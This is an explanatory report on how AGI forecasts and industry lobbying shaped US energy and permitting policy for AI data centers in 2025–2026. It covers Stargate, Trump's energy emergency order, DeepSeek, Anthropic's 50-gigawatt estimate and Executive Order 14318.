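OpenAI did not state in its written announcement how much power Stargate would need. In September 2025 the company equated the $500 billion with 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. A year earlier, it had estimated $20 billion per gigawatt.

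Trump promised help with power. "I'm going to help a lot through emergency declarations," he said, "because we have an emergency." He said he would make it easy for the companies to generate electricity at their own sites, an arrangement known as behind-the-meter power. When a reporter asked whether he would rescind Biden's week-old order opening federal land to data centers, Trump answered, "No, I wouldn't do that," and added that it sounded like something he would like, but he revoked the order six months later.

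Two days after the event, Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he could approve power plants for AI data centers himself, without years of waiting, and that putting the two side by side "was largely my idea," Utility Dive reported. Companies had been trying to do this for some time. In November 2024, FERC had voted 2–1 against an agreement that would have let an Amazon data center take more power from the Pennsylvania nuclear plant next to it. The majority included Mark Christie, whom Trump made FERC's chairman in January 2025. Christie objected to data centers taking over existing plants, because other customers lose that power, but he supported building new plants for data centers.

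Stargate's first site, in Abilene, needed few approvals from the Trump administration because Texas largely regulates its own grid and issues many of the permits.

He also said in Davos that the United States needed to double its energy to compete in AI. He had made the same claim about electricity in September 2024. Doubling American electricity use would add roughly 4,100 terawatt-hours a year, almost five times the highest projection Lawson and colleagues collected for all data centers in 2030.

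### The national energy emergency

Trump signed Executive Order 14156, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (Federal Register, 2025), the day before the Stargate event. The order states that the country's capacity to produce, transport, refine and generate energy is "far too inadequate." It blames the policies of the Biden administration and of states in the Northeast and on the West Coast. The dangers it lists include high prices, an unreliable grid and hostile foreign powers.

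A declaration under the National Emergencies Act lets a president use special powers that Congress has placed in other laws. Most of this order, though, directs agencies to look for emergency procedures they already have and use them for energy projects:

- Agencies had 30 days to list projects that could get emergency treatment under the Army Corps of Engineers' rules for building in wetlands and waterways. They then had to report on progress at least every 30 days.
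- They had to make a similar list for the Endangered Species Act, which has its own emergency procedure. The interior secretary also had to convene, at least once a quarter, a committee that can exempt projects from part of that act.
- An agency that wanted to take private land or use the Defense Production Act had to send the president a recommendation. The order itself did neither.
- The Defense Department had 60 days to report on weaknesses in the military's energy supply. The order made a military construction power available to the Army Corps to fix them.

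The order does not mention AI, data centers or NEPA. Its closest reference to AI or data centers is a warning that high demand for energy "to power the next generation of technology" will make shortages worse. Trump addressed NEPA the same day in a separate order, which directed a White House council to issue new guidance on environmental reviews within 30 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Hosts Tech Titans at Press Conference Linking Energy and AI* (2025).

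White House officials cited AI when explaining the emergency to reporters. One called the emergency "crucial because we are in an AI race with China," according to Newsio's *Trump to declare national energy emergency* (2025). CTV News (2025) reported that an official also named oil and gas production and lower costs for consumers as aims. The administration therefore used AI to promote the order without making the emergency legally dependent on it, since every finding about prices, pipelines and refineries would have stood even if demand from data centers had collapsed. Trump extended the emergency for another year in January 2026. In his Federal Register notice (2026), he again left out AI and warned only of "stalling technological innovation."

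The order is also poorly suited to the needs of data centers. It defines energy as oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, hydropower and critical minerals, which leaves out wind and solar. Yet Behr and Kirkland (2025), in *Trump ‘energy emergency’ centers on tech boom, national defense*, noted that solar plants, with or without batteries, made up most of the projects that developers had proposed to replace retiring power plants. The United States lacked enough electricity, but they also pointed out that it already produced more oil than any other country and exported the most gas.

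The order's choice of regions is also odd for an AI policy. It singles out the Northeast and West Coast, which matter more in disputes over pipelines and fossil fuels. Neither region includes Texas or Virginia, where CSIS expected about a third of the country's data-center capacity. Data centers also don't count as energy projects under the order's definitions, so a developer could seek emergency treatment for a new gas plant but apparently not for the data center next to it.

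Still, the worry about the grid had a basis. In December 2024, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which monitors the grid, had warned that most of the country would find it increasingly hard to meet demand over the next ten years. Its chief executive, Jim Robb, said that if an emergency order could speed up permits for gas supply projects, "God bless them!" But Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen called the emergency fake. In a press release quoted by Utility Dive, he said that rushing coal and gas plants into service for data centers would raise families' bills and pollute the air.

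### Did the AGI forecast lead to the order?

Altman's phone call came too late to have prompted the order. Trump had promised it at a campaign stop in Michigan on August 29, 2024, saying an emergency would help him cut energy costs in half within a year, according to Cama (2024) in *Trump says he'll declare national emergency on energy*. A week later, in a speech to The Economic Club of New York (2024), he added a second reason: "Electricity is desperately needed for AI." He also complained that China was already building huge power plants, but he did not mention AGI.

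Trump had considered emergency powers long before that. In 2018 his officials, citing national security, planned to declare an emergency and order utilities to buy two years of power from coal and nuclear plants that were close to shutting down. He gave up the plan after free-market Republicans and some of his own staff objected (Behr, 2024, *What would a Trump 2.0 'energy emergency' look like?*).

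OpenAI may have influenced Trump earlier, with a different argument. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account republished by To Vima, OpenAI executives showed him their video generator, Sora, in a Las Vegas hotel in June 2024. They asked that the government invest in AI infrastructure and override local regulations and environmental reviews so that the country could beat China. A couple of days later, Trump told the podcaster Logan Paul that AI needed more electricity than anything before it, and that "environmental impact people" were holding America back while China built.

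The timing suggests that Trump got at least part of this from OpenAI. He could have heard it elsewhere, since power companies were already talking publicly about data centers' enormous requests for power. The Las Vegas pitch, as the *Journal* describes it, also rested on China and not on a date for AGI. Altman had another route to the administration through Doug Burgum, Trump's choice for interior secretary. Kang and Metz report that the two had a relationship. Scientific American's *Here's What's in 'Stargate'* reported that Burgum spoke of an "AI battle" at his confirmation hearing and said people did not understand what was coming.

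Most likely, Trump already wanted emergency powers to expand fossil fuels, and AI gave him a new reason to use them. The AGI forecast may have helped persuade him to host the Stargate event, but announcing private investment committed the government to very little.

Trump's policies did not bring about Stargate's first data centers. Ellison said ten buildings were already under construction in Abilene. Kang and Metz report that the project had been in preparation for months, and that Altman and his partners timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit. Ellison still told Trump that the project would be "simply impossible" without him, and Son said the partners would not have decided to invest if Trump had lost. These statements make more sense if Ellison and Son meant later sites, where the companies might need federal help with power and permits.

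### Musk's objection

Within hours of the announcement, Musk wrote on X that the Stargate partners did not have the money, and that he had it "on good authority" that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. He was not a neutral critic, since he ran a competing company, xAI, and was suing OpenAI. But he was also Trump's biggest donor and held a role in the new administration.

Altman replied that Musk was wrong, "as you surely know." Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told CNBC that he was good for his $80 billion. His statement did not answer Musk, because Microsoft was a technology partner of Stargate, not an initial investor. *Sam Altman has 'changed his perspective' on Trump* (Nolan, 2025) reported that SoftBank had about $30 billion in cash.

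A company can start a four-year building program before it has all the cash, because it can borrow, bring in other investors and pay for later data centers with revenue from earlier ones. Musk's objection applied more strongly to the promise to start spending $100 billion immediately. OpenAI said in its announcement that the partners were still finalizing "definitive agreements," although Altman had reportedly told Trump that the deal was complete.

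Trump was untroubled when a reporter asked about Musk's criticism, replying, "He hates one of the people in the deal" (Fortune, 2025). In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that Stargate was ahead of schedule to secure the full $500 billion by the end of the year.

A data center that loses its financing can also leave a utility's other customers with stranded costs.

### DeepSeek

On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests. R1 was built on an earlier model, V3. DeepSeek had reported in December that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. At 1,400 watts per chip, that cluster would draw less than 3 megawatts, while OpenAI had described a data center that would draw more than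 a thousand times as much.

On January 27, investors worried that the country might not need all those power plants if a good model needed so little computing. Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, which wiped out almost $600 billion of its market value. Among power companies that had expected to sell to data centers, Constellation lost about a fifth of its value and Vistra more than a quarter.

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says that the $5.6 million covers only V3's official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out the cost of buying chips and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, and it does not indicate how much power inference needs.

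Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly what the industry should have expected. He estimated that better methods were cutting the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year, and that V3 nearly matched American models seven to ten months older. He wrote that companies spend such savings on training smarter models. He still expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027.

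Altman praised R1 but wrote that "more compute is more important now than ever before." Nadella invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. If each AI task needed a tenth of the electricity, total consumption would rise only if people ran more than ten times as many tasks. That was possible in January 2025, but nobody could yet show that it would happen.

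Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also welcomed the prospect of getting the same results for less money, which was hard to reconcile with his claim in Davos four days earlier that AI required twice as much energy.

Amodei and Altman predicted that companies would keep buying as much computing as they could get. They may well have been right, but how much computing AGI needs is a separate question. If AGI takes a fixed amount of work, better methods bring it closer and reduce the power it requires. DeepSeek therefore made early AGI somewhat more plausible and weakened the case that it would require gigawatts of power. It also cast doubt on the idea that whoever builds first gains a lasting advantage, since by Amodei's own estimate, a Chinese company with restricted access to chips was less than a year behind.

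## March to July 2025: AI companies ask for 50 gigawatts

On March 6, 2025, less than six weeks after DeepSeek's success sent power companies' shares down, Anthropic told the White House that the United States should build 50 more gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. The White House was collecting advice for an AI Action Plan, which it published that July. In the same submission, Anthropic (2025) said it expected that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027," and stated without qualification that someone would build it before Trump left office.

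Anthropic's definition required a system to match Nobel laureates, work alone for long periods, use a computer the way an office worker does, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. A program that met Altman's "AGI-ish" standard by writing excellent software could still fall well short of Anthropic's.

In a summary on its website, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." That forecast was narrower and firmer than the one in the submission.

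The power target came from a separate forecast. Anthropic projected that by 2027 the training of a single leading model would draw about 5 gigawatts, spread over clusters linked by a network. Several developers would need that much, and inference would need more on top. To supply it, the company asked the government to:

- speed up permits and enforce deadlines for them
- approve transmission lines faster
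- work with states and local governments to reduce their permitting burdens
- consider spending existing federal funds on energy projects
- look for federal sites that could hold both power plants and data centers

Supplying 50 gigawatts by the end of 2027 meant adding about 18 gigawatts a year. Anthropic later cited a figure of roughly 40 gigawatts for all the generating capacity the country added in 2024. At that pace, AI would have taken more than two-fifths of new capacity. Meeting the demand would have been even harder than that share implies, because most new American capacity was solar, wind and storage, and a gigawatt of solar panels produces a gigawatt only in strong sunlight.

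The two forecasts are also hard to reconcile. If powerful AI arrived in late 2026, a company would have to train it in data centers that were already under construction in March 2025, so power plants that opened at the end of 2027 would come too late. Those plants could supply electricity to run the new systems for customers or train their successors, which may be good reasons to build them, but Anthropic did not make that argument. It put both forecasts in the same document but did not derive either from the other, and it did not claim that powerful AI would take a 5-gigawatt training run.

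### OpenAI's submission

OpenAI answered the same request a week later. Its vice president for global affairs wrote that the American AI industry "approaches artificial general intelligence" while the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake it by 2030 (Lehane, 2025). That was the only deadline in his argument, and he gave no date for AGI and no number of gigawatts. In a summary on its website, OpenAI (2025) replaced one of his references to AGI with "AI as it advances."

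Lehane did give a reason to expect that more computing would improve models. He wrote that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it." By that formula, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If power grows in proportion to the other resources, going from 1 gigawatt to 10 improves a model only as much as going from 100 megawatts to 1 gigawatt, but takes ten times as much additional power.

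On its own, that is an argument against building ever larger data centers. Lehane's case for building them also depended on the claim that the social and economic value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially. An exponential cancels out a logarithm, so if value rose exponentially with intelligence, it could keep pace with spending, and if it rose even faster, it would eventually exceed spending. Lehane presented the claim as OpenAI's belief and gave no evidence for it.

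He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that lower prices lead to much more use. Nadella had made the same argument in January in response to DeepSeek, and it still depended on usage growing faster than costs fell.

OpenAI's requests were bolder than in November 2024, when it had told the Commerce Department that it supported NEPA's goals. Lehane now proposed "AI Economic Zones," where federal, state and local governments would speed up permits for solar arrays, wind farms and reactors. Projects there might receive categorical exclusions from NEPA, which exempt whole types of project from detailed review, or a national security waiver. He also wanted:

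- a National Transmission Highway Act, on the scale of the 1956 law behind the interstate highways, to expand power lines, gas pipelines and fiber-optic cable
- use of the Defense Production Act to put data centers first in line for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear
- government loans, tax credits and guaranteed purchases of computing

The Energy Department was considering whether to lease its land for data centers, and on May 7 OpenAI gave it a more practical account of what the company needed. Park (2025), who led OpenAI's policy work in the United States and Canada, asked for at least 300 buildable acres per site, stable ground, industrial quantities of water and a local supply of electricians and pipefitters. The minimum acreage is modest, since 300 acres is about 13 million square feet, less than half the floor space of the 5-gigawatt data center in OpenAI's 2024 document.

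Park also asked for low-interest loans, deadlines for government reviews and electricity rates designed for large, steady customers. He did not mention AGI or a number of gigawatts, and he would not commit OpenAI to using the land. The company still had to work out whether building there would be faster.

In June, OpenAI made its case to a House working group on AI and energy led by Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican. According to Nextgov's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025), the company's priorities were reliable and affordable energy, secure supply chains and a larger workforce.

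### What Schmidt and Altman told Congress

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on April 9. He chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organization that works on American competition with China. He told the committee that some people expected human-level AI in three to four years, and that the industry believed superintelligence could follow within a decade. He warned that if China got there first, the balance of power would change in ways nobody could predict.

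According to the committee's record, House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), he said that people were planning 10-gigawatt data centers. He thought the most likely estimate was that data centers would need another 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. He also said that many people expected the industry's share of electricity generation to rise "from 3 percent to 99 percent."

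The last figure, 99%, cannot be right, and Schmidt may have misspoken. If the 67 gigawatts come on top of the 29, the total is 96 gigawatts, which would use about 840 terawatt-hours if run nonstop for a year. Adding that to what data centers already used in 2024 would bring their share to around 21% of national consumption, with the new demand included in the total. For data centers to reach 99% while everyone else used as much as before, they would need more than 90 times as much electricity as the whole country consumes.

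*Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025) was more cautious and included none of the three forecasts Schmidt gave aloud. It described discussions of data centers using 1 to 5 gigawatts, "even up to 10." Schmidt also wrote that AGI's arrival was difficult to predict, but that policymakers must not wait.

Turk, the former deputy energy secretary, gave the same committee a much smaller range. Citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, he said that data centers had used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. He wanted Congress to keep the tax credits for clean power, because a government forecast showed that renewables and storage would make up 93% of the capacity added to the grid in 2025. He said repealing the credits would slow the supply of power to AI and cost an average household $140 to $220 a year. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior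 Democrat, asked for a better understanding of how much demand would really grow, and did not want consumers to pay for power lines and plants needed because of private companies.

In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, Altman repeated the forecast he had reportedly given Trump by phone, saying OpenAI was "now confident" that it would reach AGI during Trump's time in office (Altman 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*). He called AGI a weakly defined term and described it as a system that could handle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields. He recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told a Senate hearing in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away, which put the earliest date at 2026.

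However, Altman justified the power by customer demand rather than AGI. He wrote that people would want to use AI more as it improved, and that meeting this demand would take more chips, data, energy and supercomputers.

In his spoken answers he went further and predicted that the cost of AI would eventually "converge to the cost of energy." He reasoned that robots would make chips and other equipment ever more cheaply, but that nothing would make electricity cheaper in the same way (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). This was a long way off in 2025. The Institute for Progress estimated that electricity added only about 5% to the cost of a data center, so every other cost would have to fall about 20-fold before electricity made up half the total.

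Senator John Curtis of Utah asked how to protect ratepayers. Altman recommended "much more supply," mostly from natural gas in the near term and later from advanced nuclear reactors and fusion. New supply could lower prices only if it arrived before the new demand, which the turbine backlog made unlikely for gas. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had asked Wisconsin regulators to raise its own rates so that its neighbors would not pay for grid improvements. Microsoft's operations in the southeast of the state were making it Wisconsin's largest industrial user of electricity, at roughly 400 megawatts.

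Smith also disagreed with much of the industry about which permits were the problem. He said Microsoft typically got its state and local permits in six to nine months, while the federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months. He expected his industry to account for only 15% of the additional electricity the country would need. Manish Bhatia of the chipmaker Micron had told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that national demand would grow by an estimated 128 gigawatts over five years, and 15% of that would be about 19 gigawatts. Schmidt had given the House a much higher figure a month earlier, 29 gigawatts within two years, though he and Smith may have been counting different things.

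Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to other companies, gave some of the few current figures. CoreWeave ran more than 250,000 chips on 360 megawatts across more than 30 data centers. That is about 1,440 watts per chip, almost exactly the figure Aschenbrenner had taken from SemiAnalysis. A single 5-gigawatt training site would draw 14 times as much power as those data centers combined.

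### How Anthropic arrived at 50 gigawatts

In July, Anthropic published *Build AI in America*, the most detailed version of the industry's case. The paper used two methods to estimate that the United States would need at least 50 gigawatts for AI by 2028.

The first calculation started with forecasts for the whole world and took an American share. Anthropic relied on three outside estimates for 2028:

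| Forecast | Area | What it counts | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, 2024 | World, with a separate US figure | Computing equipment for AI, without cooling | 80, of which 56 in the US |
| RAND, 2025 | World | AI data centers | 117 |
| Lawrence Berkeley, 2024 | US | All data centers | 74 to 132 |

The United States accounted for almost half of the electricity that data centers used worldwide. Anthropic reasoned that the country had to keep pace with global growth in AI to stay at the frontier, so it would need a similar share in 2028. A 45% share of RAND's 117 gigawatts is about 53 gigawatts, close to Anthropic's figure.

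The choice of US share matters more than the choice of forecast. SemiAnalysis placed 70% of the world's AI equipment in the United States, and 70% of RAND's total would be 82 gigawatts. The share is also partly a goal. RAND's researchers extrapolated from AI chip production, which indicates how many chips the world might have to power but not where they will be used. Anthropic assumed that America ought to have almost half of them, then described the country as "on track to require" the electricity. If half the new data centers had gone to the Gulf states, the United States would have needed less power, but Anthropic would have considered that a policy failure rather than a forecasting error.

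The RAND and Lawrence Berkeley estimates are hard to compare directly because RAND's covers AI data centers worldwide, while Berkeley's covers all data centers in the United States. Anthropic wrote that AI would account for "the bulk" of Berkeley's total. If that means 60%, AI would need 44 to 79 gigawatts in the United States, a range that includes the 53 derived from RAND. The two estimates are therefore compatible, but only loosely, since 50 gigawatts would be 68% of Berkeley's low figure and 38% of its high one.

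Anthropic's other calculation started with a single training run. It expected to use a 2-gigawatt data center for one run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt data center in 2028. A "handful" of American companies would need about as much for their own best models, for a total of 20 to 25 gigawatts, which implies four or five companies. Inference would take as much again or more. Written as an equation:

*total power = companies × gigawatts per training run × (1 + inference ÷ training)*

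Five companies at 5 gigawatts each, with inference equal to training, come to exactly 50. Small changes in the inputs move the answer a long way:

| Companies | Gigawatts per run | Inference compared with training | Total gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Equal | 50 |
| 4 | 5 | Equal | 40 |
| 4 | 5 | One and a half times | 50 |
| 3 | 5 | Equal | 30 |
| 5 | 2 | Equal | 20 |

The last row shows the total if training runs in 2028 were still the size Anthropic expected for 2027. This one-year delay in growth would cut the total by 60%.

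The forecast therefore depends mostly on the 5-gigawatt figure, which outsiders had little means of checking. Anthropic said the figure matched its own projections, which it did not publish. For outside support, it cited the Institute for Progress and an October 2024 article by the law firm DLA Piper. The article described what leading AI companies themselves expected, so it was not independent evidence for the industry's forecast. OpenAI had pitched its 5-gigawatt data center to the White House only a month before the article.

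Anthropic's figures were moderate by the standards of the time. They had power growing 2.5-fold in a year, from 2 gigawatts to 5, while training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Better chips and longer training runs would have to make up the difference. Aschenbrenner had expected the largest cluster in 2028 to need 10 gigawatts, twice Anthropic's figure.

### What changed between March and July

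The number 50 appears in both of Anthropic's documents, but it does not mean the same thing in both:

| | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National figure | 50 gigawatts | At least 50 gigawatts |
| What it counts | New power, beyond what AI already had | All power for AI, including what it already had |
| Deadline | 2027 | 2028 |
| One training run in 2027 | About 5 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts |
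| One training run in 2028 | No figure | 5 gigawatts |
| Where a training run takes place | Clusters linked by a network | A single data center |
| Arrival of powerful AI | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | No date |

Between March and July 2025, Anthropic cut its estimate of the power needed for a 2027 training run by more than half and moved the 5-gigawatt run back a year. It did not point out or explain the change. The company may have revised its estimate because it had looked more closely at construction. In July it estimated that a large data center took up to two years to build, so one opening at the end of 2027 would need its permits by the end of 2025. When Anthropic set its March target, that deadline was nine months away.

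Between winter and summer, at least one leading company changed its date for the main requirement by a year. A revision of that size is understandable in a field that moves this fast, but officials were weighing decisions about power lines and power plants that would last for decades.

### Permits by 2026

Anthropic worked out its July schedule backward from 2028. Allowing up to two years for construction, developers needed their approvals by 2026. The company set out targets for projects on federal land, on the assumption that the government adopted its proposals and that shortages of money or equipment caused no serious delay:

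| Project | Main approvals | Construction finished |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | June 2026 | Early 2028 |
| Solar plants with storage | June 2026 | January 2028 |
| Short transmission lines | June 2026 | Early 2028 |
| Gas plants | Late 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Geothermal plants | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |

On Anthropic's timetable, new gas and geothermal plants would open most of a year after the data centers they were supposed to supply, and the gas date doesn't include the wait for turbines. Only solar power with batteries would be ready in time, so any other power would have to come from existing plants through the grid. Anthropic expected to need the grid in any case, because it doubted that anyone could build 5 gigawatts of generation right next to a data center by 2028. For the grid to meet that need, utilities would have to cut the wait for connecting new plants from 4–6 years to 2–3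 years.

A single late approval could hold up the whole project. Suppose a data center and its power supply need eight approvals, each with a 90% chance of arriving on time. If the delays are independent, the chance that all eight arrive on time is 43%. With four approvals, it is 66%. Removing steps can therefore help more than speeding each one up a little, which explains much of what Anthropic asked for.

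### Land, reviews, wires and connections

Anthropic mainly asked for land. It wanted the Defense and Energy Departments to lease sites in the West for data centers, near land that the Bureau of Land Management could lease for power plants. The plan closely resembled Biden's order, including the competitive leases and tight schedule, but didn't include the clean-power requirement.

Developers there would trade state and local land-use permits for NEPA reviews, which Anthropic proposed to shorten in several ways:

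- Agencies would study the general effects of AI data centers once, before choosing any sites, and reuse the results.
- They would borrow findings from earlier reviews, including a 2024 study of solar power on more than 30 million acres of western land.
- They would create more categorical exclusions, along with faster procedures for projects important to national security.
- They would review a geothermal project once instead of twice.
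- Congress would pass a narrow exemption for AI data centers on federal sites, modeled on a law for chip factories.

A data center developer might gain little by swapping state and local permits for a federal review if, as Smith testified, Microsoft could get those permits in six to nine months. The swap may make more sense for wind and solar plants, whose developers supplied Anthropic's evidence on zoning, or for data centers far larger than those Microsoft usually built. Smith saw the biggest delay in wetlands permitting, and Microsoft suggested a standard nationwide wetlands permit for data centers.

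Anthropic wanted the Energy Department to join private developers in building transmission lines and to approve the routes itself. The best-known law that allows such partnerships applies only in the West and Southwest, where two federal power agencies operate, though a 2021 law offers similar powers. The company had in mind lines a few dozen miles long within one state, and it argued that federal approval would let the government charge the developers instead of ratepayers. It also proposed a national goal of 2,000 miles of new lines a year, compared with the 55 miles of high-voltage line the country built in 2023.

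Anthropic proposed compulsory interconnection only as a last resort. It first listed changes that utilities could make themselves, such as connecting customers faster if they agree to use less power on days of peak demand, or auctioning places in the queue. If those failed, it said, the president could use the Defense Production Act to require utilities to connect projects vital to national security. Anthropic limited this proposal to training sites that had no other way to get connected, and wanted the government to announce the requirement well in advance so that utilities had time to change their procedures. It conceded that using such powers could be politically and practically difficult.

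### How much of the case depends on AGI

In July Anthropic gave no date for powerful AI, and its calculation did not depend on one, because none of the three terms in the equation is a level of AI ability. Companies would still want 50 gigawatts in 2028 even if AGI were 20 years away, as long as they kept enlarging their models at the expected rate. If somebody built AGI in 2026 with 1 gigawatt, the rest of the power would go to other uses.

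The company relied instead on two other arguments. One was that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing and energy. This had been true for years, but it doesn't show that the improvement is worth the cost to anyone besides the companies and their customers.

Anthropic also pointed to China, which had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States. Its source for that figure was a report on record additions of solar and wind, which produce their full output only part of the time. The new capacity also serves the entire Chinese economy, and Anthropic did not estimate how much of it would go to AI. The comparison therefore shows that China can build quickly, but not that it would have more power for training.

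Competition with China also justifies less than 50 gigawatts. To keep the best model in American hands, the country would need one 5-gigawatt training site, or perhaps two. Anthropic's figure of 20 to 25 gigawatts for training is based on four or five competing American companies, each with its own site. A reasonable defense is that nobody knows which company will succeed, and rivalry probably makes all of them faster. But most of the training power would then go to commercial competition within the United States, which the government would support with emergency powers and public land.

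Anthropic reported that makers of transformers and circuit breakers hesitated to expand their factories because they worried that AI's need for power "might flag." It proposed federal loan guarantees to reassure them, and a promise that the government would buy transformers, turbines and other equipment for a reserve if prices fell below a set level. Both measures would help relieve real shortages, but they would also move part of the risk of a wrong forecast from manufacturers to taxpayers.

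## July 2025 onward: federal orders on permits, public land and power plants

On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, on which OpenAI and Anthropic had submitted advice in March. The plan recommends policies to federal agencies but does not bind them. The same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which turned several of the plan's data center recommendations into instructions.

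### The AI Action Plan

In the infrastructure chapter of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which is in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, officials argued for more electricity without mentioning AGI. They wrote that American energy capacity had "stagnated since the 1970s" while China rapidly built out its grid, and that AI dominance depended on changing this. The claim about stagnation is wrong, since American power plants generate about twice as much electricity as they did in the mid-1970s, and output did not level off until the mid-2000s.

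Officials also compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, which needed new infrastructure too. In another chapter they wrote that the main obstacle to realizing AI's full benefit was slow adoption, especially in large organizations, and not necessarily a lack of models. It would be odd to emphasize adoption if they expected AI to match most professionals within two or three years.

The infrastructure chapter recommends that agencies:

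- create new categorical exclusions from NEPA for data-center work that normally has no significant environmental effect
- put all eligible data centers and their power projects through an existing fast-track process
- consider a nationwide wetlands permit that developers could use without notifying the government before construction
- make federal land available for data centers and power plants
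- keep important power plants from closing early
- give priority in grid connections to "dispatchable" plants, which operators can turn up when needed
- look for ways to have large customers manage their power use when the grid is under strain

The last idea could bring data centers online sooner than most of the others, but officials recommended only that the government investigate it.

The chapter contains no target in gigawatts and no deadline, although Anthropic had asked for both.

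### Which projects the order helps

Executive Order 14318 covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), counts training, inference, simulation and the production of synthetic data equally. A project qualifies for help if it meets any one of these conditions:

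1. Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
2. It adds more than 100 megawatts of demand.
3. It protects national security.
4. The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

A data center must need more than 100 megawatts for the order to cover it, so every covered data center meets the second condition. The other conditions matter mainly for what the order calls covered components, which include power plants, gas pipelines, transmission lines, chips and network equipment, along with the factories that make them.

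The order's threshold is low for a policy about AGI. It equals the power Aschenbrenner attributed to the largest training cluster of 2024, and is one-fiftieth of the power of the data center OpenAI had proposed to Biden's officials. A company can use the order to build a data center used only to answer customers' questions.

The order lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power, plus any other "dispatchable baseload" source, but not wind or solar. The list is not exhaustive, so a secretary could still designate a solar farm. On the timetable Anthropic published that same month, solar plants with batteries were the only new power source that could be ready as early as the data centers, so the order favors slower sources.

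### What the order does about permits

Trump gave agencies ten days to list their existing NEPA exclusions that might help qualifying projects, so that other agencies could use them too. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, was to coordinate new ones. An exclusion can cover only actions that normally have no significant effect on the environment, so exclusions suit a substation or a short access road better than a multi-gigawatt gas plant. Opponents can challenge an agency that applies one too broadly.

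The order's rule on federal money may have a larger effect. NEPA applies to major federal actions, and a federal loan can be one. Under the order, agencies presume that a loan or grant covering less than half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to require a review. The Energy Department could therefore lend $49 billion toward a $100 billion data center without a NEPA review if the project needed no other federal approval.

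The fast-track process is called FAST-41, named after a title of a 2015 transportation law. The Permitting Council can publish a project's review schedule online. It can then admit eligible projects to a fuller program in which federal agencies coordinate their reviews and commit to dates. The agencies still apply the same environmental laws.

Trump also addressed two other common federal delays:

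- **Endangered species:** wildlife agencies would assess common construction activities once for the next ten years, instead of starting over at each site.
- **Wetlands:** the Army had 180 days to decide whether data centers needed a nationwide permit of their own.

The Environmental Protection Agency was to revise its rules on air, water and toxic substances to speed up projects on both private and federal land. It was also to find polluted industrial sites that developers could reuse.

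The order is less specific about financial support. Trump directed the commerce secretary to launch an initiative that "could include" loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. He named no sum, and the whole order was subject to the funding Congress had provided.

### What became of Biden's conditions

A single sentence revoked Biden's Executive Order 14141, ending its conditions on clean power, model security, investors, safety evaluations and other customers' electricity bills.

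Trump kept the offer of land but dropped most of what the government had asked for in return. Of the dropped conditions, the security rules matter most to the AGI argument, because winning a race achieves little if a rival can copy the winning model. A commercial developer that leases land under Trump's order does not have to protect its models in any particular way, though the Action Plan calls for high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies and for keeping foreign adversaries' equipment out of American AI infrastructure.

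The Energy Department and the Army brought back some conditions in individual deals, asking developers for extra power plants, protection for ratepayers, or computing for military use.

### Data centers on Energy Department land

The Energy Department started looking for data center sites before the July order. In April 2025 it identified 16, and Cohen (2025) reported that the department wanted construction to begin that year and data centers to open by the end of 2027. In July it chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It said in *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* that it could select partners by the end of the year.

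By December 2026 the largest project was at a fifth site, Portsmouth in Ohio:

| Site | Developer | Data center | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | SB Energy, with OpenAI as tenant | 10 gigawatts | First 0.8 gigawatts due in 2028 |
| Paducah | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 gigawatts | Completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Negotiating a lease |
| Idaho | Apparently none announced | No figure | Selection had been due in December 2025 |
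| Oak Ridge | None | No figure | Department turned proposals down for now |

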